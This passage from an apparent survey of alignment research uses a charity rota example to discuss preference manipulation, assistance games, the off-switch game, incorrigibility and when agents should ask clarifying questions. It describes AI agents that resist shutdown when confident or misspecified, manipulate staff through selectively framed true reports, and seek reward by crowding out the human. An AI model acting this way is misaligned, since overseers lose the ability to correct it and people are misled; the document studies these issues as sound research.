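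The proposal covers personal advice and treats immediate preference as a reasonable objective for work such as coding and summarising. The charity's task is mostly office work, but a weekly thumbs-up from the coordinator has the same weakness as the reassured user's ratings. Waiting before asking would help if the coordinator's enthusiasm wore off. It wouldn't help against the persuasive plan, because by week twelve the staff would judge the plan by wishes they had formed because of it, and would report no regret. Checking whether the regulars still come would be a better test, since the answer doesn't depend on what the staff have learned to like.

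### Teaching or manipulation?

An agent that never influenced anyone would not be very useful to work with. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often welcome, as in education. Suppose the agent shows the coordinator that most newcomers who leave do so after two early starts in a row. The coordinator, who used to give newcomers the early shifts, now wants to keep them off those shifts. Hardly anyone would object to this influence, but the Monday reports also changed what staff wanted. Carroll and colleagues point out that a DR-MDP can't always distinguish such cases, because the same mathematics can describe welcome influence or manipulation, depending on how it is interpreted.

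Researchers have proposed several tests. The table applies five of them to the two cases, assuming the agent explained why it showed the coordinator the figures on newcomers but never said why it chose reply rates for the reports.

| Test | Figures on newcomers | Monday reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staff endorse the change afterwards | Pass | Pass |
| Wishes change only a little at a time | Fail | Pass |
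| Every statement is true | Pass | Pass |
| Staff's beliefs become no less accurate | Pass | Fail |
| Staff know the purpose and can refuse | Pass | Fail |

One condition Kanwal and Tran propose, that the person later endorses the change, has the same weakness as judging by final wishes. Their limit on the size and speed of changes would rule out a change of mind that good evidence produces in an afternoon, yet allow one that misleading reports produce over months. The limit also needs a baseline, such as what a human tutor would have done. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

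Their condition on accuracy works better because it concerns what people believe, not just what the agent tells them. Every figure in the Monday reports is true, but the staff end up thinking the volunteers are content. Someone would have to ask the staff what they believe and compare their answers with the attendance records to discover this. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit conflict between people's short-term wants and deeper values, and to keep people's options open while their goals are uncertain.

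*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) gives a version of the last test in the table: influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Transparency alone isn't enough. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a meal. The message is transparent but could still be manipulative. Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference. Roughly, influence is manipulative when its source cares whether it works but not whether it gives the person good reasons. Training on approval fits that description closely, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the user was convinced or flattered.

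*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) warns that even honest argument can lead to harm if the person lacks important information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

The figures on newcomers are an easy case because the coordinator already wanted to keep volunteers, and the figures corrected a belief about how to do so. The tests give less guidance when the change concerns what someone ultimately cares about. After weeks of working with the agent, the director might come to value fair shifts more than sign-ups, even if every fact was correct and nothing was hidden. The director would call this progress in week twelve, though they would have called it a loss in week one. Carroll and colleagues conclude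 that somebody has to make a value judgement about which changes count as improvements, as do Kanwal and Tran.

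## Can the AI treat the goal as unknown and learn it?

The objectives so far have all stated, correctly or not, what the agent should achieve. Another approach is to give the agent the objective of achieving whatever the staff want. The agent starts out unsure what that is and treats what they say and do as evidence. The standard model is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined as a game between a human and a robot.

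### The parts of the game

An assistance game has eight components:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as the current rota and the list of volunteers;
- Aᴴ, the human's actions, such as editing a draft;
- Aᴿ, the robot's actions, such as proposing a new shift pattern;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the transition probabilities, which depend on what both of them do;
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that stands for what the human wants;
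- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for each step, which depends on θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each value of θ;
- γ, the discount factor.

Only the human knows θ, but both players know the starting probabilities. At each step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share a reward function, but the robot can't calculate its reward without knowing θ. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding either as a separate goal.

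The robot's own objective never changes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help that person get coffee, not to pursue coffee for itself.

### Learning first and maximising later

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, separates the learning from the work. The robot watches a person, infers a reward function that explains their behaviour, and then maximises it. At the charity, the agent might watch for a fortnight and then spend ten weeks pursuing its best guess, with no way to learn from a correction in week five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no more to learn should act as if the average of the reward functions it still considers possible were the true one.

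The method also assumes that the person acts as they would if nobody were watching, but acting that way is often a poor way to teach. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are better, without knowing by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, they would lose 0.02, but the robot would infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

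Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach gave better results on all three measures. The coordinator might similarly draft a slightly awkward rota that makes a principle obvious.

### One edit to a newsletter

Suppose the charity's agent considers only two goals and gives "more sign-ups" a probability of 0.6 and "better retention" 0.4. In week two, it drafts a newsletter that opens with an appeal for new volunteers. The coordinator moves the appeal to the end and opens with thanks to the regulars. The agent estimates that someone who wanted sign-ups would make this edit with probability 0.2, and someone who wanted retention with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the edit under that goal, then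 divides by the sum of the two products, 0.44.

| Goal | Before the edit | Chance of the edit | Product | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sign-ups | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 3/11 (27%) |
| Better retention | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 8/11 (73%) |

The agent now favours retention, but not overwhelmingly. A second edit like this would lower the probability that the goal is sign-ups to 3/35, or about 9%, if it were independent evidence. If the coordinator rearranges every newsletter this way out of habit, the agent would be counting the same habit twice.

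Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best possible pair of policies depends only on the current state and these probabilities. In principle, the agent can forget the newsletter by week nine, because 3/11 and 8/11 already reflect it. This works only while the list of goals stays the same. If the agent adds "fairer shifts" to the list in week six, it has to work out how likely the edit was under the new goal. An agent on a long task should therefore keep the original record as well as its conclusions.

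### A reason to accept correction

An agent with a fixed objective has little reason to let people stop it, since being stopped usually lowers its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can change this. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

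Suppose the charity's agent is considering a recruitment drive. The drive is worth 10 points to the staff if they want sign-ups and −6 if they want retention, and doing nothing is worth 0. Before the newsletter edit, going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. Proposing the drive and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the staff will stop it if they want retention. After the edit, going ahead is worth about −1.6, so an agent with nobody to consult would drop the plan, but proposing it is still worth about 2.7.

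If U is the action's value to the human, the gain from deferring is

min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The first term is the benefit the agent would miss by doing nothing, and the second is the harm it would risk by going ahead. Before the edit they are 6 and 2.4, so deferring gains 2.4. If the human always decides correctly, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

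The result depends on the agent treating the human's decision as information. If the agent modelled being switched off as a random event, waiting would never be better than its best alternative.

### When the reason disappears

Staff sometimes give the agent the wrong answer. Suppose they do so with a fixed probability, whatever they want. The more confident the agent already is about what they want, the lower the error rate at which it expects to do better by going ahead without them.

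| Agent's confidence that staff want sign-ups | Gain from deferring if staff never err | Error rate above which deferring loses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 29% |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.6% |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example, where an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, the assistant should book without asking. An answer could mislead because the assistant misheard it, or because the user was lying or deceiving themselves. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing from deferring and does worse whenever the human makes a mistake.

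An agent is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But ignoring people is a problem when the agent's confidence is misplaced. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the model, which was to avoid having to specify the right reward. Whether the agent defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, and those may be just as hard to specify.

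Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The agent may also know things that the staff don't. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows the action's value, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side private information. In that setting, an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off. If the charity's agent has read 200 exit surveys that the coordinator hasn't seen, it may expect the coordinator to reject a good plan for lack of that information. Telling the coordinator more doesn't always solve the problem, because in some cases the AI has less reason to defer to a better-informed human.

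The last difficulty gets worse as the agent learns. A LessWrong article on *updated deference* points out that an uncertain agent, instead of deferring to people, can learn what it can from them and then act without them. Once it has learned everything it can, their decisions give it no new information. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has finished learning. If it had learned the right goal, it might serve people well without deferring to them. But if its evidence leads it to a wrong goal, it will resist correction just as an agent with a fixed wrong objective would.

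### Can anyone afford the planning?

In an assistance game, the agent has to choose actions that work well across all the goals it considers possible, while allowing for what it might learn next. This is generally intractable in games where two players hold different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because the only private information is the goal, θ. An assistance game can therefore be rewritten as a partially observable MDP, in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state, in this case the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation required by a further exponential factor. Even so, until recently researchers had solved only toy versions with fewer than 20 possible goals.

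In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the blueprint. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The assistant has over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

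Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a simulated human using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the blueprint mostly puts blocks in the wrong places and loses points, so it learns to stop placing them. The reward is also noisy, because it includes points for the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes be wrong. PPO had to use this reward alone to learn both what the human was building and how to help.

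Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. It also suggests promising actions and estimates how well the game will go from here. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate sequences of actions and choose between them. The design extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, by using predictions where AlphaZero could rely on known rules. After each training game, the program shows the network the blueprint, so the network learns to predict goals from correct answers instead of noisy rewards.

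These are the averages over 1,000 houses that were not in the training set, with a simulated human as the partner:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the tree search after training did not change these results, so the advantage came from better training, not from extra computation during the game.

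The researchers also tested the assistant with real people, who built the same house repeatedly with different partners. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI that had learned by imitating such an expert. Its responses to corrections impressed participants. If it built the walls too high and the human removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra row.

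This shows that an agent can learn a detailed goal from someone's actions while working beside them. But the human in the game has a complete blueprint and the training program could count every correct block, while the charity has no equivalent of either. To train chatbots this way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions, having one language model play a user with one of those tasks, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge would look at the hidden task and not at the user's approval, the assistant wouldn't earn a reward by fooling the simulated user, though it could still earn one by fooling the judge.

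### What theory can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. At first, neither knows how the other will interpret an action.

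Their measure of failure is

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

The human's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action. If there are four goals, and the human and the assistant each have ten possible actions, there are 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ pairs of policies, or 100 trillion, which is too many to check.

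Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms whose regret grows roughly like T^(3/4) when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the partners' average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of the best possible average. If the partners share a code from the start that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows like T^(1/2), which is as slow as possible apart from logarithmic factors. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, because it would mean randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

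The human has to follow an algorithm too. In the proof, the human rarely changes what their actions mean, and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. The same approach is reasonable in an office, where the coordinator could help by using the same comment to mean the same thing every week.

The guarantee is of little use over twelve weeks. With ten actions each and 60 working days, the main term of the slower bound is over 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the total reward can't exceed 60. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, a number the charity doesn't know how to produce. The guarantee allows goals to change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover the kind of influence the Monday reports had on the staff. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this condition.

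### Reading an action as a hint

Some assistance games are much easier because the human can make the goal clear with one action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot each add one block to a half-built stack. The goal is either shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

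Suppose the human wants shape A, and the robot initially gives it a probability of 25%. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes people act as if they were alone, it treats this as the only good move for shape A but one of two equally good moves for shape B. The probability of A rises only to 40%, so the robot builds B. Putting a block on top would only confirm B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below a third, no move by the human can prevent the mistake, however rational the robot assumes they are.

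The proposed robot also considers that the human may choose an action to communicate their goal. Someone who wanted B could have put a block on top, which would have made B certain with no extra effort. Since they didn't, the robot concludes that they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution if every goal has its own signal and no signal takes the human any extra effort. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

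They tested the method in a simulation of this two-goal example, not with people, and it reaches certainty only if the human is almost perfectly rational. In the newsletter example, the same reasoning would raise the agent's confidence that the coordinator wants retention from 73% to near certainty. If the coordinator only thought the thanks read better at the top, the agent would be nearly certain of something the coordinator never meant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of concern by arguing that such a robot is more responsive to the human whether or not its model is accurate. That helps when someone is trying to correct the robot, but a responsive agent can also overreact to an edit that wasn't meant as a hint.

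The objection that planning takes too much computation therefore has the best answers. Special cases need little computation, and AssistanceZero can handle an enormous number of goals if it can train in a good simulator. The other objections concern what goes into the model, and more computing power doesn't remove them.

### A goal that isn't on the list

In the newsletter example, "fairer shifts" has a probability of zero because the agent never considered it, and no evidence can raise that probability. If the coordinator actually cares about fairness, the agent will still divide its belief between sign-ups and retention, and may become very confident in one of them.

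*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this kind of error can also remove a robot's reason to accept correction. In its example, a programming mistake gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign in 10% of cases. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but under the faulty function the harmful action looks best for every value of θ, so the robot ignores an instruction to shut down. In half of those cases (5% of the total), the human loses 50 points. This lowers the human's average by 2.5 points, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

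If the robot instead has a hard-coded rule to shut down when told, the human can get an average of 0.9. But in another version of the game, the robot can avoid situations where the human can give that instruction, and the losses return. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the goal is no substitute for a shutdown button that works even when the rest of the design is wrong.

The best reply is to let the list of possible goals grow. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that states each goal in ordinary language. To test a goal, the system asks a language model to play someone with that goal and measures how likely the model is to say what the user said. The list also includes an "Unspecified" goal, for which the model plays someone with no particular aim. If that goal explains the user's words best, the system proposes new ones. For example,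 "I'd like something refreshing" fits neither "I want cocoa" nor "I want noodles", so the list needs another entry.

This deals with gaps the agent can notice, but it doesn't help when a wrong goal explains the evidence fairly well. If "better retention" gives the newsletter edit a probability of 0.8 and "Unspecified" gives it 0.5, the agent has no reason to add a new goal, even if "fairer shifts" would have given it 0.9. Ma and colleagues tested their method on grocery shopping and simulated household tasks, with a language model as the user. Those tests were much easier than discovering what three members of staff care about.

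### Misreading what people do

The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in the newsletter example came from the agent's model of the coordinator. If the coordinator moves appeals to the end of every newsletter regardless of the goal, the two probabilities should be equal. The edit would then be no evidence about the goal, and the agent would have revised its estimate of the goal without a reason.

A common model assumes that people are mostly rational but sometimes make mistakes, more often when little is at stake. Real behaviour can differ a lot from this. Laidlaw and colleagues compared simulated builders with real people, who completed an average of 80% of a house in ten minutes. Models trained only to maximise reward finished nearly all of it, while the best model that only imitated people finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75% and also predicted people's individual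 actions fairly well. Assistants trained with such combined models generally worked best.

The reply is to learn the model of people from data. This worked in Minecraft with only 18 recorded sessions from five people, but they were all copying a blueprint, so the researchers knew what each action was for. Records of the coordinator's edits don't show the goal behind them. The same edits could come from someone who wants retention and writes carefully, or from someone who wants sign-ups and strongly dislikes pushy newsletters. Collecting more edits won't distinguish these explanations unless the two predict different behaviour in some situation. So far, the objection has only a partial answer, and only where researchers can observe people pursuing known goals.

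### No goal yet, or several

The definition of an assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the first step, but a coordinator who forms preferences only after seeing two draft rotas doesn't know it at the start. Adding more goals to the agent's list and spreading its probabilities more widely would still treat θ as an existing fact that the agent is unsure of, when the coordinator hasn't formed those preferences yet.

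*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the model should allow incomplete preferences, where a person has no ranking of two options. This describes the coordinator in week one more accurately, but it doesn't explain how the preference will form, or which draft an agent should show first when that choice might affect the answer.

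The model also includes only one human. Suppose the director sees the newsletter after the coordinator and moves the appeal back to the top. The probability of this edit is 0.8 if the goal is sign-ups and 0.2 if it is retention, so the agent's probabilities return to exactly 0.6 and 0.4. The edits show that the two people want different things, but the agent's probabilities are the same as if it had seen neither edit, and it will keep looking for evidence about a shared goal that the two don't have.

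Giving each person their own θ would let the agent conclude that the director wants sign-ups and the coordinator wants retention, but the agent would still need a rule for combining the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing objectives for later work.

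## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that doesn't know what the staff want can learn from what they do, as in the newsletter example, or it can ask them. Asking is usually faster, but it takes somebody's time, and the answer may be wrong or come too late. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh these tradeoffs in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting now. An agent should ask when that gain outweighs the burden of asking.

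### The value of an answer

After one edit to the newsletter, the charity's agent gives "better retention" a probability of 8/11 and "more sign-ups" 3/11. Suppose it now has to choose a plan. A plan that serves the right goal is worth 10 points to the staff, and one that serves the wrong goal costs them 5. Acting on the likelier goal is worth

(8/11) × 10 − (3/11) × 5 = 65/11, or about 5.9.

If the coordinator's answer settled which plan was right, the agent would always choose that plan and earn 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 65/11 = 45/11, or about 4.1. The agent should ask if the losses from asking, including the coordinator's time and any delay while the agent waits, total less than that.

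The same figure comes from multiplying the chance of being wrong, 3/11, by the 15 points between a right plan and a wrong one. A second edit that lowered the chance of sign-ups to 3/35 would cut the value of the question to about 1.3. The general rule is

value of an answer = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected reward after each) − (best expected reward now)

Leaving aside the burden of asking, the expected value of a question is never negative if the agent's probabilities are sound. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Averaged over the possible answers, any fixed plan has the same expected value as it does now, so an agent that can switch plans after hearing the answer can't expect to do worse. The agent gains nothing from asking if it would do the same thing whatever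 the answer.

A question can therefore settle a lot of uncertainty and still be pointless. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the coordinator is more worried about losing students or retired volunteers. If both groups leave because of the same hurried induction, the agent should fix the induction either way.

### What changes the sum

| Situation | Acting now | Acting on the answer | Value of the answer |
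|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.9 | 10 | 4.1 |
| A mistake can't be undone and costs 20 | 1.8 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Staff spot any mistake, and the repaired plan is worth 8 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| The answer comes after a third of the work | 5.9 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| The answer is wrong one time in ten | 5.9 | 8.5 | 2.6 |

An email to every volunteer belongs in the second row because nobody can unsend it, while a draft rota belongs in the third because staff will look at it anyway.

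The fourth row assumes that damage is proportional to the work done on the wrong plan. The answer still helps with the remaining two-thirds of the work, so it keeps two-thirds of its value.

In the last row, the coordinator might misunderstand the question or answer in a hurry. If the error rate reaches 3/11 (about 27%), the answer is worth nothing, because the agent has as much reason to trust its earlier belief as the answer.

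### Letting a language model play the user

A real agent has no table of points and no neat list of two goals. REVOIR, the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, uses a language model to fill in both. At each turn in its question-answering version, it works as follows:

1. The model writes down five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
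2. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the five intents and writes the answer that user would give.
3. After each imagined answer, REVOIR updates its probabilities, drafts a response and scores the draft against the possible intents. The average score, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR also estimates the value of responding immediately. If the user can correct a bad response, this includes an imagined correction and a second attempt.
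5. It asks the best question only if asking is worth more than responding.

Users set the length penalty by choosing how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the limit has no penalty, and one at twice the limit has a penalty equal to the difference in value between a perfect response and a useless one.

REVOIR did best on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in its examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

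The gains were smaller on factual questions with several valid readings. With a small Llama model, REVOIR scored 0.544 out of 1 after about four questions, while ordinary prompting scored 0.541 after 3.8. Answering immediately scored 0.495, so there was little to gain from asking. With larger models, REVOIR had a clearer lead over prompted agents. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method tested on the small model that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, which is consistent with the third row of the table.

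Extra reasoning did not replace this calculation. With reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only after a second question. It also doesn't yet handle questions and partial steps of work mixed in any order, which is how the charity's agent would spend most of its twelve weeks. All the users in these tests were simulated.

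### Removing details on purpose

An agent can't calculate the value of a missing detail unless it notices that the detail is missing. *LHAW* tests whether agents notice by deleting information from complete instructions. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and MCP-Atlas (choosing and using software tools).

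A language model first picks out the details in each instruction. It estimates whether the task would fail without each one and whether an agent could guess it, then deletes one or two that are important and hard to guess. In one payroll task, it deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, which left the agent with an attendance file, a list of pay rates and a spreadsheet to create.

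The deleted details fall into four kinds. For each kind, the table gives an invented equivalent at the charity and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on MCP-Atlas, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked.

| What is missing | Equivalent at the charity | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce | "Prepare something for Saturday" | 42% | 73% |
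| Constraint: rules and limits | No maximum number of shifts per person | 37% | 78% |
| Input: which data to use | Two sign-up lists, one of them out of date | 41% | 84% |
| Context: background knowledge | "Ask the usual crew" | 92% | 92% |

Only 12 tasks lacked context, so the last row says little.

The researchers then ran agents on each shortened instruction. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled it in themselves. They discarded instructions that had turned into a different but valid task. The final set has 285 variants, 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

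These are the results for all five models on MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | about 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | about 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | about 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | about 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | about 7 |

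GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. Asking often did help in code repair, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its code repair runs and did not improve. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 percentage points.

The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they told it the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they told it the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so the 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points.

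The set-up makes asking easier than it would be at the charity. The agents' prompts included the warning "This task may be missing critical information" and an instruction to use the tool for asking the user. Without that warning, they might have noticed fewer gaps. The simulated user also answered immediately, never got annoyed and had the complete instruction, so *LHAW* covers details that somebody knows but left out, not goals that nobody has settled. The models it tested are now about a year old, so its scores will probably become outdated sooner than the differences it found between kinds of gap.

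### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these variants to measure how learning a missing detail late affects an agent's success. They gave agents the detail at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agents had asked. On MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, compared with 80% when they had full instructions. Their success rate fell to 50% when they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and to 39% at seven-tenths, about the same as when they never learned it (40%).

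Missing inputs were less urgent. Agents succeeded 46% of the time if they got the information early, 36% if they got it halfway through, and 33% if they never got it. An agent can often find the right file by searching, but it can't find the purpose of the work that way.

According to the abstract, an agent that gets any answer after the halfway point does worse than one that gets no answer. The detailed results mostly don't support this. In code repair, agents that learned the goal nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The samples are small, and in the office tasks, the timing of the answer had no clear effect when the goal was what was missing.

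When models could choose when to ask during the office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Vague software requests

Newer models still stop asking questions too soon. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real commissions from Upwork, a freelancing site, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client until it chose to stop, and then built the software without further contact. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, built software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks.

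For two smaller models, the researchers also varied when the agent could ask:

| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Much of the gap between the last two columns probably comes from questions the agents didn't ask. Across nine models, agents typically ended the conversation when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

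More surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking as they worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with current requirements. Better record-keeping might fix this, and the larger models may not have the problem. The result doesn't mean that the charity's agent should ask everything in week one, because the simulated client knew every requirement from the start and never changed any. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange.

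Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, simulated more varied clients. They wrote 341 vague requests for games, apps and websites, and based the simulated users' personas on real conversations between developers and coding agents. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient. Vague users kept answering but revealed little. New requirements often appeared in later rounds because users had changed their minds.

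### Training a model to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, solely to write questions about incomplete bug reports. Running a coding agent after every set of questions would have taken too much computation, so they based the reward on the questions themselves. A set scored higher if it was specific to the report, asked only for missing information that the user could provide, and focused on the details that matter most for a repair, such as error messages.

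On 250 bug reports, a separate coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions asked and 41.6% with the full report. It fixed 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three bugs, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as when the agent asked no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering the information it works from. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else probably contributed. Even the fully trained model mostly asked questions that the full report couldn't answer or that the incomplete report had already answered.

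### Too few questions or too many?

If an agent guesses without saying so, someone has to notice when it guesses wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from up to 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The researchers also showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong choices and 79% of its right ones, so they couldn't tell wrong choices from right ones.

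This changes the third row of the earlier table, where a question was worth only 0.5 because staff spotted every mistake. If they miss 78% of mistakes, and each missed mistake counts as a loss of 5, the question is worth 3.3.

Questions the agent could answer itself do less damage, but they are easy to avoid. If the attendance records show when newcomers leave, the agent should read them before asking the coordinator. On the benign gaps in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2's success on MCP-Atlas fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20 and may be chance.

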